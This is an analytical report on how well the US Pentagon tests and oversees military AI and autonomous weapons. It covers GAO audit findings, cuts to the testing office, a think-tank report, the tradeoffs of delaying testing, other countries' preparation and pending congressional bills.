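The number of weapon programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. The office had about three programmes per civilian post before the cut, nearly six in June 2025 and just under four in January. If the list had stayed at 265, the January figure would have been almost six. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing, so not all of the 92-programme drop represents lost oversight.

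Two gaps matter particularly for AI. Staff told GAO that they lacked expertise in electronic warfare, such as drone jamming. In February 2026, the office also oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition. Staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid legally required tests, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

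GAO concluded that weapons with undocumented faults were more likely to reach troops, but it did not identify any that had. Its figures are strong evidence that the Pentagon has less capacity to check its weapons, but because they do not separate AI systems from other weapons, they are only indirect evidence of how well it tests AI.

#### The dispute since the order

In November 2025, Hegseth defended faster buying by saying that the department meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". His reasoning is that when a weapon arrives late, troops have to fight with something worse. Steckler quotes two former testing directors who said the staff cut could leave the force with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most". Late weapons and unreliable ones can both endanger troops, and which danger is larger depends on the weapon.

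Congress responded with a law requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. But the 2027 budget request proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

By the end of July 2026 the Pentagon had also taken the testing office's annual reports off its public website. A defence official said that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is real because details that are harmless separately can be revealing together. But adversaries have had years to copy the old reports, so withdrawing them mainly affects other readers.

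In a letter of 12 August, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), two Democratic lawmakers asked Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the cuts. They noted that the law requires an unclassified version of each report. They also wrote that the department had not carried out any of the 13 recommendations on testing policy that GAO made in December 2025. These included giving testers a say earlier in a programme and gathering users' opinions throughout. According to GAO, the department had agreed fully with seven and partly with five.

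### The Atlantic Council's warning

In August 2026 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, concluded that military AI "is outrunning the authorities, testing practices, and training" that troops need in order to trust it in the field. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) argues that American forces should expect poor or missing connections in most future operations. The recommendations include settling who has authority over an AI system from development to retirement, testing it in conditions absent from its training data, and passing users' complaints to developers faster.

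Daniels reached this view by consulting experts and examining specific cases, including the Pentagon's drone and counter-drone efforts, a Marine Corps simulation project, and the experience of Tesla and the tractor maker John Deere in getting customers to trust automation. This method is good for finding and explaining problems, but it can't show how common they are or whether the gap is growing.

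Leidos, Primer AI, Latent AI and Edge Case supported the work. The Atlantic Council says its donors agree to leave it in control of the content. Still, some of these companies sell military AI, and the report's advice to prepare troops to use AI with "earned confidence rather than reflexive doubt" suits their commercial interests. Experiments and accidents have shown that users can also trust a system too much.

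The conclusion fits GAO's findings, but the expert commentary around them is less independent than it looks. Daniels also supplied the outside comment in Military Times' article on the GAO report. Jack Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, advised Daniels and gave Steckler an interview. These people are well informed and their shared view is worth hearing, but repeated quotes from them do not count as separate sources.

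Industry surveys add little evidence on whether preparation keeps pace with deployment. IBM sells AI, and its survey of 600 technology leaders measures readiness more than the ability to keep operating without AI.

### Slow drones and fast software

Much of the evidence on physical systems suggests that deployment is slow. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon "continues to struggle to deliver technologies quickly and within budget". The Navy awarded a contract for a new version of the Fire Scout uncrewed helicopter in 2012 and flew it a year later, but did not clear it for operations until 2019 and decided in 2024 to retire it.

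People also still do most of the flying. Steckler writes that every uncrewed system in Ukraine needs at least one human pilot. In January 2026, the chief executive of The Fourth Law, which makes autonomy systems for drones, called the state of drone swarms "overstated". Pilots who fly drones by hand every day are already practising what they would have to do if automatic guidance failed.

Software can reach users much faster than hardware. GenAI.mil gained more than a million users in about six months, whereas the Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, took seven years to go from contract to clearance. Any gap between preparation and deployment is therefore likely to be widest for decision-support tools.

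A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats code written by AI as "unverified input" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). A person must approve AI-generated changes to any function that affects safety or security, and developers remain accountable for the result. They must also record which models and versions they used, which would help investigators trace a fault.

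The instruction requires parts of the department to continuously monitor the performance of AI-enabled capabilities while they are in use. This goes further than the responsible AI principles GAO examined, which came in a memo and were not binding. It might also give a clear answer to the three officials who didn't know about monitoring. But Harper describes no requirement for units to show that they can work without the software, and it is too early to know whether developers follow the rules.

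### The cost of waiting

Delay can kill people as well. Steckler writes that for a nation fighting for its life, fielding a system too late can be as deadly as fielding it too early. In an invented example, a new counter-drone system would save two lives a month, and three more months of testing would therefore cost six. Let *q* be the chance that the system has a serious fault, *c* the chance that testing would find it and *D* the number of people the fault would otherwise kill. Waiting saves lives on average only if

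*qcD* > 6

If *q* is 20% and *c* is 80%, the fault would have to kill more than 37 people to justify the delay. A fault that makes a drone sometimes miss would not kill that many, but one that might make a missile battery shoot down an airliner easily could. The force could do better than either choice by sending the system first to units with no other protection and continuing to test it.

Rushing a weapon's development does not always save time. The American THAAD missile-defence system began testing in 1995 and failed for years, partly because its development was rushed, according to its manufacturer. The Army did not field it until 2008. More recently, the Pentagon fielded Switchblade drones relatively quickly, but limited early testing left them unprepared for jamming in Ukraine.

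The argument about delay also applies much more strongly to testing than to fallbacks. A headquarters can write a plan, print its maps and practise working by hand while it waits for new software. The practice takes staff time but need not delay the software.

### Britain, Ukraine, Israel and China

The United States has the best-documented weaknesses partly because its independent auditors publish their findings. Comparing countries by public findings can therefore make an open government look worse than a secretive one.

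| Country | Main public evidence of preparation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Outside audits, court records and some test results | Fallbacks tried, time to switch and work done without AI |
| Britain | Named officers responsible for AI, and a first progress report | Incidents, and systems refused or withdrawn |
| Ukraine | Large-scale pilot training and constant use in battle | How headquarters would cope without their software |
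| Israel | Press reports about targeting in Gaza, and official denials | Whether staff can work without the tools |
| China | Official criticism of commanders, and reports of counter-AI training | Results of exercises |

Britain's Ministry of Defence has admitted that it is short of qualified people, but that doesn't show whether British units are better or worse prepared than American ones.

Ukraine is probably the best prepared to lose a drone or its guidance. It has more than 30 drone training centres, according to Steckler. Approving a new drone took one or two years before 2022, but is now quick, which makes replacements easier to get. A soldier told Steckler that if a system goes wrong, "we simply stop using it." A headquarters that depends on a single system for its map, target list and messages could not do that.

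The debate over Israel's Lavender system is mostly about how carefully officers checked its output, which doesn't establish whether they could do the job without it. China's military is reportedly training troops to attack an enemy's AI, which suggests that it takes the vulnerability of these systems seriously. But being able to disrupt an enemy's systems doesn't mean a force can cope with losing its own.

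Allies also depend on one another. A study that the Atlantic Council published with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist in March 2026 warned that interference with the alliance's AI could affect NATO's ability "to see, decide, and act under pressure". The study explores what might happen and does not measure members' readiness, but it gives NATO a reason to measure it.

### Bills before Congress

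The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require some of the missing records. Autonomous weapons and military AI would have to let human operators supervise and intervene, and include fail-safes that enable manual control. The systems would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would set up a repository to record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

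The draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of AI. The manual-control requirement would help an operator take over a weapon, but it would be less help to a targeting cell that has to find and check targets after its software fails. The committee would also make the testing office responsible for confirming that systems work against a realistic enemy, but the administration wants to cut that office's budget.

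A draft from the House Armed Services Committee would create a central repository of testing facilities across the country and allow regional testing centres. This could help small companies find somewhere to test a drone, but it would not replace the independent officials who judge whether the test was good enough.

The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate's version stalled on 14 July, when a vote to begin debate failed, and by mid-November committee staff were negotiating a compromise, Greenberg Traurig reports. If Congress does not pass a final bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire. The Democrats, who won both chambers in November, would then start again. Jack Reed, whose bill supplied much of the Senate's AI text, is in line to chair the committee that would write the next draft.
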